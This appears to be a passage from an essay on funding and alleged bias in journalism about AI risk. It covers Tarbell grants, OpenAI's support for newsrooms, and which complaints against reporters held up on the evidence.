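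Tarbell replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, and that attempts to discredit their work showed why the funding was needed. Articles it supports can carry a line disclosing the funding. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* quotes such a line and complains that most readers scroll past it. The newsletter reports, based on Tarbell's public list of grants, that the centre pays an average of more than $7,600 an article, and up to $20,000. A grant of that size may have to cover months of investigation, and it doesn't show whether the resulting article is accurate.

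A better objection comes from an equally hostile newsletter, Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*. Its writer accepts that a funder may never edit a sentence, but argues that a rich patron who commissions only painters whose work he already likes will fill the galleries with one kind of painting without giving any orders. The writer calls this "selection power" and says that most of Tarbell's 2025 funding came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is also one of the largest donors to AI safety.

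This is a real problem, because a firewall stops a funder from changing an article but not from choosing who writes it. The writer's test for it is weak, though. He applied for a Tarbell grant as somebody who welcomes AI, and wrote that a rejection would show that the centre was buying a viewpoint. If an unbiased centre accepted one applicant in ten, it would reject him 90% of the time, and a biased centre would reject him nearly always, so he would learn almost nothing from a rejection. A better test would compare articles that carry the disclosure line with articles about AI by other reporters at the same newspapers.

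The hostile newsletters and the left-wing critics also disagree about what the money does, and they can't both be right about its main effect. Natasha Lennard argued in the Intercept that talk of extinction distracts people from data centres, while the writer at Amuse on X thinks the same network of donors is paying journalists to stir up fear of data centres.

AI companies pay for journalism as well. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. An OpenAI executive said such partnerships showed that the technology could benefit society. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training for newsrooms and journalism schools, beginning with the schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern. A local paper that depends on this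 help has its own reason to be careful about what it prints. None of these grants proves that anyone slanted a story, but readers should know about all of them.

### Interested people who were right, and wrong

A complainant's stake in the dispute is a reason to check the complaint, and some complaints have held up much better than others. Mowshowitz counted Steven Adler among the positive reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But Adler's complaint that the *Times* had wrongly said the book left its key terms undefined did not depend on his sympathies, because he gave page numbers that anyone with a copy could check.

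Alexander had more at stake than Adler. His complaint about the Charles Murray passage held up, but he had much less support for his claim that the passage was revenge. People who complain about an article can point to its words but usually have to guess at the reporter's motives, and the hostile media effect is most likely to mislead them when they guess. The students in the 1985 experiment also guessed at motives, and concluded that the editors' personal opinions were opposed to their own.

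Some complaints were unsupported. The LessWrong commenter who accused Metz of sneering at AI risk had linked to an article that didn't mention AI risk, and Collier's essay doesn't justify Rob Bensinger's harsh verdict on it. Yudkowsky had more success with his objection to the essay, which Collier printed with her reply.

Critics of alarm have had to retreat too, as the Popular Science writer did in 2015 by adding a correcting note.

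OpenAI was also an interested party when it complained to NBC about a reporter's funding. A group that appeared in the story had paid part of the reporter's salary, and readers were entitled to know that. But the funding couldn't show whether the story was wrong. To show that, OpenAI would have had to point to a false sentence, as Adler did.
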